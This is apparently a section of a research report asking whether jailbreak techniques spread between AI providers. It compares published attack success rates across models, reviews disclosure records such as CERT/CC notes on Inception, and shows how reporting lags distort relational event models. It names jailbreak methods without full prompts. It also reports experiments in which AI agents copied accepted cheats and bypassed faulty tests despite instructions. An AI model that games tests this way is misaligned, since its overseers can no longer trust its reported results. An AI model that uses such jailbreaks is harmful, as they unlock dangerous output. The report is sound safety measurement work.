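In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published techniques on ten models from four companies. They used the same harmful requests throughout, and the same AI model judged every answer. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, every technique succeeded at least half the time. The newer GPT-5.1 was much harder to break, and the techniques succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six techniques never worked on it, but JAIL-CON-CIT worked 94% of the time. That technique never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, so a single success rate for OpenAI would mean very little.

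Resistance to one technique also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tried 20 prompts on 25 models from nine providers and succeeded 62% of the time. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, tried a second technique on the same models and a newer one, and succeeded 71.3% of the time. Google's models did badly in both tests. The first technique succeeded at most 10% of the time on OpenAI's three GPT-5 models, but the second succeeded at least 35% of the time on every OpenAI model.

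The same technique can work better on one provider's model in English and on another's in a different language. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tried two techniques on six models in ten languages, using 200 harmful requests. In English, a technique called Logic Jailbreak produced unsafe answers to 61.0% of the requests on GPT-4o and 6.0% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The other technique, which they label Andrius25, had a success rate in English of 15.0% on GPT-4o and 0% on Sonnet 4. In Turkish, its success rate was 5.0% on GPT-4o and 44.0% on Sonnet 4. A provider that tested only in English could miss a technique that works well in Turkish.

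| Technique | Tested by | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIL-CON-CIT | Fang and colleagues | 0% (GPT-OSS-120B) | 100% (Qwen3-14B) |
| Adversarial Poetry | Bisconti and colleagues | 0% (GPT-5 nano) | 100% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Logic Jailbreak, English | Atil and colleagues | 6% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 80% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Andrius25, Turkish | Atil and colleagues | 5% (GPT-4o) | 94.5% (Qwen2.5-14B) |

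A jailbreak's success also depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from five providers with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. The success rate on Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 18.10% with single prompts and 73.35% in conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.74% and 24.68%. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was instead lower in conversations, at 7.9% compared with 34.1% for single prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it was the most resistant of all the models in conversations.

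Individual prompts may transfer less well than techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents. Excluding one level of the test where the agents were instructed to comply, 83 attacks made at least one model send money without permission. More than half of those worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five. Payment fraud differs from getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request, but the result suggests that shared weakness will seem rare if a researcher treats almost every prompt as a separate technique.

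Jailbreak prompts developed on one model have had mixed success on others. The best method in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, had an average success rate of about 43% on other models. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on an open Qwen model succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites transfer rates of over 45% to GPT-4 and Claude 1, but older results like these are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

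### Why jailbreaks transfer

The most informative recent work on the causes is Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They combined 33 techniques with 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A prompt's *strength* on a model was the average score of the model's answers for how harmful and useful they were.

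The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. A model represents each prompt internally as a list of numbers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar models also shared many weaknesses, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer. This correlation could have other causes, since models in one family may also have had similar safety training.

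Angell and colleagues therefore increased the similarity themselves. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that were strong on the retrained model became more likely to work on the other. This is better evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, although the training may have changed other things too.

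If this also holds for commercial models, a model trained on a competitor's answers could pick up some of the competitor's weaknesses. The same jailbreaks would then work on both companies' models even if no attacker had taken a jailbreak from one to the other. But the study included no closed models, and outside researchers can't measure similarity this way without access to a model's internal representations, so for most providers they have to rely on success rates.

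### Adding success rates to a relational event model

A table of success rates has one cell for each technique-provider pair that might be in the risk set. If technique X doesn't work on any of provider D's models, X cannot have a first record there, so the researcher should remove the pair from the risk set. If X works some of the time, the researcher can keep the pair and add the success rate as a covariate.

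Differences in how well a jailbreak works across providers can affect the results more than contagion does. In the earlier comparison of C and D, contagion with a coefficient of 1 raised the chance that C would have the next record of X from 0.5 to 0.621, because C shared more users with B. That calculation assumed that X worked equally well at C and D. The table below shows what happens if it does not, assuming that the hazard is proportional to the success rate.

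| Success rate of X | Chance of C, no contagion | Chance of C, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same at C and D | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| 60% at C, 6% at D | 0.909 | 0.943 |
| 60% at C, 0% at D | 1 | 1 |

With success rates of 60% and 6%, C would very probably be next even if nobody copied anything. A researcher who left out these rates could mistake this for contagion through the users that B and C share. If X cannot work at D, the record at C provides no evidence about contagion. Including success rates helps prevent false findings of contagion but leaves even fewer informative events.

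The hazard may not be proportional to the success rate, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, a technique that works 6% of the time has a 71% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and one that works 60% of the time is almost certain to work at least once. This shrinks the tenfold difference between C and D to a factor of 1.4. The researcher can allow for this by using the logarithm of the success rate as the covariate and estimating its coefficient, which would be 1 if the hazard were proportional to the rate and 0 if the rate made no difference. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the cost of reliably breaking a model, which might be a better covariate.

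A technique with a success rate of zero in a test may still work. GPT-5 nano resisted all 20 poetry prompts, but a technique with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. If the researcher removes a pair and a record of it then turns up, the relational event model will have treated a real event as impossible. Removing a pair only after many failures, in several languages and on all of the provider's models, would be safer.

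An unsafe-answer rate above zero does not prove that a jailbreak technique works. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the English requests both with Logic Jailbreak and without any jailbreak. The covariate should therefore measure how much the technique raises the rate of unsafe answers.

### Why the table goes out of date

Every new model or fix can change how often jailbreaks succeed against a provider's models. Conley and Chang call their study a snapshot and warn that model updates can change the ranking. Settings can also make a large difference. Turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. The article keeps the results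 from that day, and a separate leaderboard has the current ones.

A relational event model needs the success rate at the time of each event. Researchers can keep a table of these rates up to date for published techniques, because Fang and colleagues' system turns a paper into a working test in 28 minutes on average. Rates for past dates are harder to reconstruct because providers withdraw old models.

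Testing too late can also bias the results. If X appears at D in March, D fixes the flaw in April and a researcher tests the model in June, X will seem not to work there. The researcher would then remove a pair that had an event. The low success rate in June is a consequence of the event recorded in March, so it cannot explain that event.

### What an experiment on copying looks like

None of these tests can show how a technique spread, because the researchers tried it on every model themselves. The poetry study alone could produce a first record for nine companies on the same day, because its prompts succeeded on at least one model from each.

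To measure copying, a researcher has to control who sees what. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade getting around the test.

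In one experiment, Vaid added between zero and three cheats, labelled as accepted, to the record agents saw of their teammates' work. Each condition had 78 agents.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For each model, every condition used the same system with the same ability to cheat, so shared weakness cannot explain the differences between conditions. A common cause cannot explain them either, because Vaid decided how many cheats each agent would see. Not every model copied, and in another experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

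Vaid also reports a larger gap for Luna, with 94% of agents cheating after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. This comparison seems to come from teams whose records contained their own members' work, so Vaid had not chosen which agents saw a cheat. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have produced both more cheats to see and more cheating afterwards. A hidden common cause like this would widen the gap, which was 90 percentage points here and 52 when Vaid assigned the exposure, though the settings also differed in other ways. The same caution applies to the experiment with networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted the first cheater in each network but did not control which agents cheated after that.

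A common cause alone was also enough to produce cheating. When single agents read one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. Of the 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence, 4 cheated. The sentence resembles a public post that reaches everyone at once.

Copying could be hard to recognise afterwards. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for matching text would have missed the influence. Grouping jailbreak prompts by similar wording could miss copying in the same way. Failure also deterred the agents less than it did the players in Chen and colleagues' online game, who hardly ever reused attacks that had failed against them. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

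These results come from AI agents working in teams and do not show how often human attackers copy jailbreaks. No comparable experiment exists for attackers and providers. A researcher would have to choose at random where a working jailbreak succeeds and then wait to see whether people use it elsewhere, which would mean allowing real misuse. Vaid could also run the same model dozens of times in each condition, but a provider such as Google cannot be duplicated. Once a technique has worked at one provider, the researcher cannot stop people attacking other providers from hearing about it, so there would be no unexposed group for comparison.

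## Records and cases of jailbreaks at more than one provider

Nobody can run such an experiment on real providers, so a study of jailbreaks has to rely on dated records. No public source appears to supply reliable first records for several providers, but five kinds of record contain part of the data required for a relational event model.

| Record | Who makes it | Date it gives | Providers covered | What is missing |
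|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collections of shared prompts | Academic researchers | When someone posted the prompt | Those that posters target, often OpenAI | Private sharing, and the date a prompt first worked |
| Threat reports | Providers | When the company published | The company itself | Misuse it did not notice or chose not to publish |
| Bug bounty reports | Testers | When the tester sent the report | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | Nearly all of them, because they are confidential |
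| Vulnerability notes | A coordination centre | When it told each company, and when it published | Any company a tester names | Techniques that nobody reports to the centre |
| Incident databases | Organisations that monitor the news | When the case reached the news | Those in the headlines | Cases without press coverage |

### Prompts that people share online

The collection Shen and colleagues made in 2023 is dated, but it gives an idea of who shares jailbreaks. Its 1,405 prompts came from 14 sources: 509 from websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and 2 from open datasets. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each. A researcher looking for people who carry techniques between providers would do best to start with those 28, because someone who posts only once can't be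 tracked over time.

The dates in the collection are posting dates. A prompt may have worked for weeks before its author posted it, or never have worked.

The collection also leans towards OpenAI because Shen and colleagues chose Reddit forums by counting posts that contained the word "ChatGPT" and used the same keyword to find Discord servers. The collection would miss any separate forums where people were attacking Google's models, so a technique could seem to reach Google later than it did.

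The sources were also active at different times. The prompts from one Discord server, BreakGPT, date only from April to September 2023. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the prompts until August, but from September about three quarters came from websites. A researcher could easily mistake a change in where people post for a change in how techniques spread.

*JailbreaksOverTime*, a later dataset about the same year, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Its creators wanted to know how quickly jailbreak detectors go out of date. They say that real traffic from the providers would be the most accurate source, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. They took some of the jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and relabelled them by hand because they considered the original labels inaccurate. The rest come from their simulation of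 how users picked prompts by votes on JailbreakChat.

A prompt dated 9 June in this part of the dataset was therefore popular on that date, but possibly nobody used it that day. The creators chose this method partly because they assumed that people first discover a successful jailbreak and then adopt it widely. Any contagion a researcher found in these dates would, to some extent, reflect that assumption.

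*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent data. It analyses 198 jailbreaks and similar flaws that an automated system found between January and May 2025 by monitoring Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter. The system stores 47 pieces of information about each one, including when it appeared and how people reacted. This collection seems closer than any other public one to what an event model needs.

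The system gives priority to Reddit threads with many comments per upvote. This is a sensible way to find important jailbreaks, but it favours techniques that people are already discussing. Techniques that never caught on will be under-represented, so a study of this collection would probably overestimate how readily techniques spread.

Gasmi and colleagues then ran their own tests of the jailbreaks on nine commercial models and found that they transferred between models only to a limited extent. The tests show which models a jailbreak works on, but not when anyone first used it on them. The post's date is again the only one from outside the project.

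They also argue that online communities often find flaws weeks or months before formal security assessments do. If they are right, mixing the two kinds of record is risky. If provider A's records came from forums and provider B's from professional testers, A would repeatedly appear to lead B by several weeks, even if attackers used each technique against both companies on the same day.

Larger datasets are not necessarily more useful. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combines 2.2 million conversations, but most are ordinary and only some have timestamps. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's messages and the model's both have high toxicity scores, which does not identify the technique. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) contains 114,000 jailbreaks generated by applying 912 strategies to 125 starting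 prompts. These may be useful for testing a model's defences, but they are not records of real events, which a relational event model needs.

### Reports to companies and the public

Providers see far more misuse than outsiders do, and some publish threat reports about it. Each report covers one company's services, and the company decides which cases to include and when to publish. Anthropic has promised to give its threat reports to government partners before publishing them, so those partners will learn of cases before other readers do.

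Outside accounts of malicious use are often too vague to code as events. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking, but they name no technique, provider or date of first use in either case.

Bug bounty reports would be better records because each has a date and an author, but hardly anyone outside the companies can read them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accept only selected testers, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a tester may tell more than one company about a technique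 that works on several companies' models.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Users of Google's products can mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no space for describing the method. A study that relied on bounty reports would be seriously biased, because it would have few records from Google or xAI, whose models were the two that FAR.AI broke cheaply in its tests.

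Anthropic announced a more promising program in June 2026. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks hacking abilities, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same technique to other companies. If testers report a technique to several companies and publish the dates, researchers could compare when they tried it on each company's models.

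Testers can also report jailbreaks to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies and later publishes a note. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, so CERT/CC's notes may become a fuller source.

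A vulnerability note may not name every provider at which a technique works. In January 2025, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reported a jailbreak called Time Bandit and named only OpenAI's model. The technique may have failed elsewhere, or nobody may have tried it there. An event model would treat both possibilities the same way, as pairs that stayed in the risk set without an event.

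Incident databases depend mostly on the news. A typical entry in the OECD's database, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak*, is dated 11 August 2025. Its AI-written summary credits the security company NeuralTrust and names only one provider, OpenAI.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, four days earlier. NeuralTrust was not the only group to report a jailbreak of the new model. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes reports from several groups of researchers. The launch is the obvious reason for the timing, so this is a case of common exposure limited to one provider. But launches could also make a technique falsely appear to spread between providers. If the same testers try their favourite techniques on each new model, the records will follow the order of release, and a technique will always seem to have reached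 the newest model from the others.

Records can also cluster without a single technique spreading. In July 2026, four research teams reported four different ways of jailbreaking AI models within ten days, according to *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. A researcher who grouped all four under one broad label would record a technique spreading within ten days, whereas separate labels would produce four first records and no spread.

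### Two jailbreaks at eight companies, spring 2025

The most detailed public record of jailbreaks at several providers is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Dave Kuszmar reported one jailbreak, which he named Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the other, which has no name. CERT/CC listed eight companies as affected by Inception and seven by Liddle's jailbreak, which makes 15 technique-provider pairs. CERT/CC told the companies privately before it published the note on 25 April 2025.

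| Provider | Inception | Liddle's jailbreak | When CERT/CC notified the company | Recorded status for Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | Affected | Affected | 6 March | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Affected | Affected | 6 March | Not affected |
| Meta | Affected | Not listed | 18 March | Unknown |
| X (Grok) | Affected | Affected | 8 April | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Affected | Affected | No date | No entry |

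If a researcher used the publication date, 15 first records would fall on the same day. These records would give the model no evidence about contagion, because no provider's case would come before another's.

The notification dates are worse, though they look more useful, because they establish only when CERT/CC contacted each company. They would put Inception at five providers on 6 March, at Meta 12 days later and at X 21 days after that. With the 10-day half-life from the worked example, the count of providers already reached would have decayed to 2.18 when Meta's record arrived. If the contagion coefficient were 1, Meta's hazard would be almost nine times as high as it would be without earlier cases. This pattern would look like a technique moving through the industry.

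The status column can also mislead. DeepSeek appears as "Not Affected", although CERT/CC lists it among the affected companies. In its statement of 27 March, DeepSeek accepted that the report described a jailbreak, but considered it a traditional one and not a flaw in the system's architecture. A researcher who relied on this column would exclude a real event because of a disagreement about terms.

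CERT/CC also publishes the note as a machine-readable file, in which a company's status can only be "known affected" or "known not affected". Only DeepSeek has an entry, and its status is "known not affected". A program that read only the status fields would therefore find no affected providers, although the text in the same file lists eight.

CERT/CC reported that almost the same wording worked on all the affected models, and called this a "systemic weakness". That is good evidence that the models had a flaw in common. Microsoft and OpenAI probably had a closer connection, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. But a shared flaw could explain the sequence only if different people also found it independently, and CERT/CC credits only one person for each jailbreak.

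Kuszmar may have routinely tested all the companies' models, in which case the order of any records would reflect only the order of testing. Or he may have tried the other models because he had succeeded with one, in which case he would have carried the technique between providers, a small case of contagion. A log of which model he tried first and why he moved on to the next would show which happened, but CERT/CC did not publish one.

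The note is also a biased sample of jailbreaks. Gasmi and colleagues found limited transfer among jailbreaks from online communities in the same months, whereas the two jailbreaks in the note, Inception and Liddle's, worked almost everywhere. That probably gave CERT/CC more reason to publish a note about them. A study based on such notes would overestimate how often providers share a weakness.

### Inception again, late 2026

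CERT/CC said in 2025 that various affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only company statement it published was from DeepSeek. Anthropic had not sent CERT/CC a statement.

In December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported that a security researcher had tried Inception on Claude again. According to its article, *Anthropic* (2026), he and colleagues from CERT at Carnegie Mellon had described seven jailbreaks in July. Claude was vulnerable to two, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he found that the same Inception prompts still worked. He complained that Anthropic did not answer his messages. The site does not name him, but it links to an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. AInauten's summary of that article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, attributes it to Kuszmar.

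If this one person's account is accurate, Inception worked on Claude about 19 months after CERT/CC first listed Anthropic as affected. Possible explanations include that Anthropic's fix may never have covered these prompts, or that it may have worked on the models of the time but not on later ones. The dates of the fix and of any tests in between would distinguish these two explanations, but nobody has published them.

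The case provides little evidence about how techniques move between providers, because it concerns only one, but it shows a weakness in using first records. The pair of Inception and Anthropic leaves the risk set in April 2025, so the relational event model ignores later events involving that pair. A researcher could instead return a pair to the risk set after a fix or a new AI model, and study repeated events. That would require reliable dates for fixes, which the word "resolved" evidently does not provide.

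Kuszmar's persistence also affects the sample. He reported Time Bandit in January 2025 and Inception that spring, so at least two of the techniques in CERT/CC's notes come from the same person. Without his work, the public record of jailbreaks would look rather different.

### A report that received no answer, October 2025

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of extremely harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave described this in an article published on 3 August 2026.

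A study that used the article's date would put the record in the wrong year, and one that used xAI's own publications might not include it at all. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, so the same person may again be behind records at more than one provider. The article does not give a date for each company, so it is impossible to tell whether success with one model led him to another.

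The episode shows that the lack of a public record can have more than one explanation. If xAI has no public record of a technique, attackers may have ignored xAI, the technique may have failed there, or somebody may have told the company and nothing happened.

### Fable 5, June 2026

The events around Fable 5 have unusually precise dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. It received the US government's order to suspend access at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic could only describe what it understood the reason to be. On 30 June the company explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, and on 1 July it restored access.

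Anthropic did not disclose when Amazon's researchers first got past the safeguards, which is the date an event model needs. It was presumably between 9 and 12 June, but it could have been earlier if the researchers had access before the release.

People also disagreed about whether the technique was a jailbreak. On 13 June, Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that a cybersecurity company's chief executive saw the research as defensive. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but still trained a classifier to block it. The technique counts as a jailbreak under the definition used here, but another researcher could reasonably leave it out.

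The timeline contains one first record, at Anthropic, and no sign that it prompted detection at other providers. OpenAI's and Moonshot's models could find the same vulnerabilities, but Anthropic did not report that anyone had to get past those models' safeguards, and getting help from a model that doesn't resist is not a jailbreak.

Ordinary users had no access to Fable 5 during the suspension from 12 June to 1 July, so attackers could not jailbreak it. A researcher who treats each model as a separate target should remove Fable 5 from the risk set for those 19 days, but one who treats each provider as a target should keep Anthropic in it, because its other models remained available. Attackers who wanted the strongest model may have switched to another company in the meantime. Any resulting rise in that company's jailbreak records would be due to the suspension, not to a technique's success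 at Anthropic.

### Grok and Gemini, August 2026

On 20 August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covered cryptographic context injection. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, had developed the technique and used it to make Grok leak users' personal data. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but the attack still worked when the technology site Ars Technica reported on it. According to SC Media, the technique also got past the safety rules of Google's Gemini. The next day, Townsend (2026) published *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*.

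The order depends on which dates the researcher uses. If both records are dated by the news coverage, Grok and Gemini first appear at the same time. If the researcher uses the June report for Grok and the August coverage for Gemini, the technique seems to have taken about two months to spread from one company to the other. But SC Media does not say when the technique succeeded against Gemini, and it could have done so before it succeeded against Grok.

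The method worked on both companies' models, which suggests a shared weakness, and SC Media describes the flaw as a fundamental one in how AI models process information. There is no sign that different people discovered it independently. Most likely, someone with a working technique tried it on a second model, but the two records would look the same if someone had planned to test both models from the start. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know who tested Gemini, when, and whether they already knew the method worked on Grok.

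The technique may have affected a third provider. Earlier the same week, reports described an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, and SC Media calls that attack similar. The press coverage is too brief to show whether it used the same technique or only had a similar result, in which case it doesn't belong in this sequence. Counting attacks with similar results would make the technique appear to spread much more readily between providers.

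### How many usable events there are

These notes, reports and articles yield 21 technique-provider pairs for seven identifiable techniques: eight for Inception, seven for Liddle's jailbreak, two for cryptographic context injection, and one each for Time Bandit, Echo Chamber, the Amazon technique and the technique Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. By the rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient, 21 pairs would be enough for a model with two coefficients.

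Only three of the seven techniques have public records at more than one provider, and none of the three has a separate, reliable date of first success at each provider. A model that stratifies by technique therefore could not estimate contagion from any of them. The public record contains some evidence of shared weakness, and of testers who may have carried techniques between companies, but it does not yet contain a sequence that a relational event model could use to properly compare the two explanations.

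## What fails when providers cannot see each other's events

People can copy only what they know about. Martínez Bustos therefore recommends his method only where actors can at least partly observe each other's behaviour. Governments easily meet this condition when they ratify treaties, because they do it in public and the researcher's data contain the same events that other governments saw. With jailbreaks, the people who might copy a success see different things from the researcher trying to detect the copying.

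### Whose knowledge the model uses

Attackers choose which technique a provider will face next, so they are the ones who need to know about earlier cases. An attacker knows about their own successes, public posts and what other attackers tell them. A provider knows what its staff find in its logs and what outsiders report. A researcher usually knows only what somebody has published.

Suppose an attacker gets technique X to work at provider A in January and at provider B in February. A's staff notice in March, and A publishes a report in May. The success at A led to the one at B, but the record of the first success could not have, because it didn't exist in February.

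The count of providers already reached is therefore a substitute for what attackers know, and it can be too low or too high. In the worked example, cases of X at A on day 0 and at B on day 5 gave X a count of 1.207 on day 10. If B never publishes its case, the researcher's count is only 0.5. Attackers still know about both successes, so the hazard of X at C is still 3.34 times the baseline. Explaining this with a count of 0.5 requires a coefficient of 2.41 instead of 1. If the dataset were full of techniques half-recorded in this way, the researcher would overestimate the effect of each success.

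The count is too high when it includes cases that attackers never heard about. For example, a tester may get technique X to work at provider A and report it confidentially. Many such records would pull the coefficient towards 0, because they would raise the count without changing what attackers do.

Even if the list of cases is complete, the coefficient depends on what share of attackers know about the success at A. Suppose those who know are three times as likely to break B with X as those who don't. If all of them know, the hazard at B triples, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.10. If only 20% know, the hazard is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times as high, and the coefficient is 0.34. A researcher who compared a year of open posting on Reddit with a year of private sharing on Discord might conclude that attackers had become less inclined to copy, when in fact fewer of them knew about the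 success at A.

Martínez Bustos allows for actors who can observe only some of the others. Measuring exposure by shared users fits this idea better than counting all the providers a technique has reached, because someone who uses both provider A and provider B is more likely to know what works at A. But the overlap between two providers' users is only a rough guide to what attackers tell each other.

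### Two sequences distorted by reporting lags

A *reporting lag* is the delay between a technique's first use at a provider and the provider's first record of it. When lags differ between providers, a common cause can look like copying, or copying can seem to run in the wrong direction.

Suppose somebody publishes jailbreak technique X, and attackers use it at providers A and B on day 1. A takes 2 days to record its case and B takes 9, so the records are dated day 3 and day 10. The model will treat the case at A as a possible cause of the case at B, even though nobody carried X from A to B. With a half-life of 10 days, the count for X is 0.616 on day 10, and a coefficient of 1 would make the hazard at B 1.85 times the baseline. With the true dates, neither case would add to the other's count, because both happened on the same day.

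In another sequence, attackers get X to work at A on day 1 and copy it to B on day 4. A takes 10 days to record it and B takes 2, so A's record is from day 11 and B's is from day 6. The model may well detect the contagion, but X will seem to have spread from B to A.

| | Post causes both cases | Attackers copy from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| First use at A | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| First use at B | Day 1 | Day 4 |
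| Lag at A | 2 days | 10 days |
| Lag at B | 9 days | 2 days |
| First record at A | Day 3 | Day 11 |
| First record at B | Day 10 | Day 6 |
| Apparent history | Copying from A to B | Copying from B to A |

An official who was misled by the second sequence and wanted to stop the next outbreak at its source would concentrate on B, whose staff found the technique in 2 days, and overlook A, whose staff took 10 days.

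Records reverse the true order of two cases whenever the source's lag exceeds the other provider's lag by more than the real gap between the cases. Suppose the lags at both providers are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 10 days, so short lags are common and long ones are rare. The records will then reverse the order of cases one day apart 45% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. They will reverse cases three days apart about 37% of the time and cases 30 days apart only 2.5% of the time. If attackers copy as fast as the players in Chen and colleagues' online game, records with lags like these will contain almost no information about who copied whom.

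More data would reduce the effect of random lags on the estimates, but not the effect of lasting differences between providers. If provider A always takes 2 days to detect misuse and provider B always takes 9, every technique that attackers try at both on the same day will seem to move from A to B in a week. Adding more techniques would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. A researcher who knew the typical lags could subtract them, but measuring a lag requires knowing when the misuse began. Long lags also affect records of alien species, although ecologists know roughly how long those lags are.

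Recording only the month of each case would be a poor way to handle uncertain dates, because Martínez Bustos's test requires finely dated events and assumes that no contagion happens within a single time step. If attackers copy within days, monthly data will place the original and the copy in the same step. He mentions methods for handling events that share a date, including one that considers every possible order, but no such method can show which provider was first.

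### Cases that nobody records

If attackers carry X from D to B and D never publishes its case, the case at B will have no visible predecessor. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the same problem in Hawkes processes, where a model may attribute an event to the background rate when an unobserved event triggered it. This error adds to the underestimate that Reinhart and Greenhouse found when triggered events went unobserved. Reinhart is discussing events outside the study area or before the study began, but the events of a provider that never publishes are unobserved in much the same way.

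This error lowers the coefficient, whereas the one in the half-recorded example raised it from 1 to 2.41. In that example, the missing case occurred alongside a recorded one, so the coefficient for the recorded case included the effect of both. That cannot happen here because there is no recorded case alongside the missing one. A researcher who doesn't know which situation is more common cannot tell whether missing cases make the estimate too high or too low.

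A silent provider matters more when there are few providers. Five providers form ten pairs between which a technique could move, and if one provider publishes nothing, the researcher cannot observe four of those pairs. Among 50 countries, one silent government would affect only 4% of the pairs. Martínez Bustos's test worked better with fewer actors, as long as there were enough behaviours, but his simulations contained every event with its correct date. With five real providers, one company's slow reporting or silence affects a large part of the data, and there are too few other companies to average out the effect.

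### Reports of events that did not happen

Some records are false. A provider's staff may mistake an ordinary failed attempt for a successful jailbreak, or a journalist may name the wrong company. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Fritz, Mehrl and colleagues, 2021) develops a relational event model for data that contain some false events.

In their model, each pair has a rate of true events, which depends on the history as in an ordinary relational event model, and a rate of false events, which is constant and the same for all pairs. The computer starts with provisional coefficients and randomly labels each event true or false. The probability of "true" is the pair's rate of true events divided by the sum of its two rates. The computer then re-estimates the coefficients using only the events labelled true, with the others left out of the history. It repeats the labelling and re-estimation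 many times, and the researchers combine the results from the later rounds.

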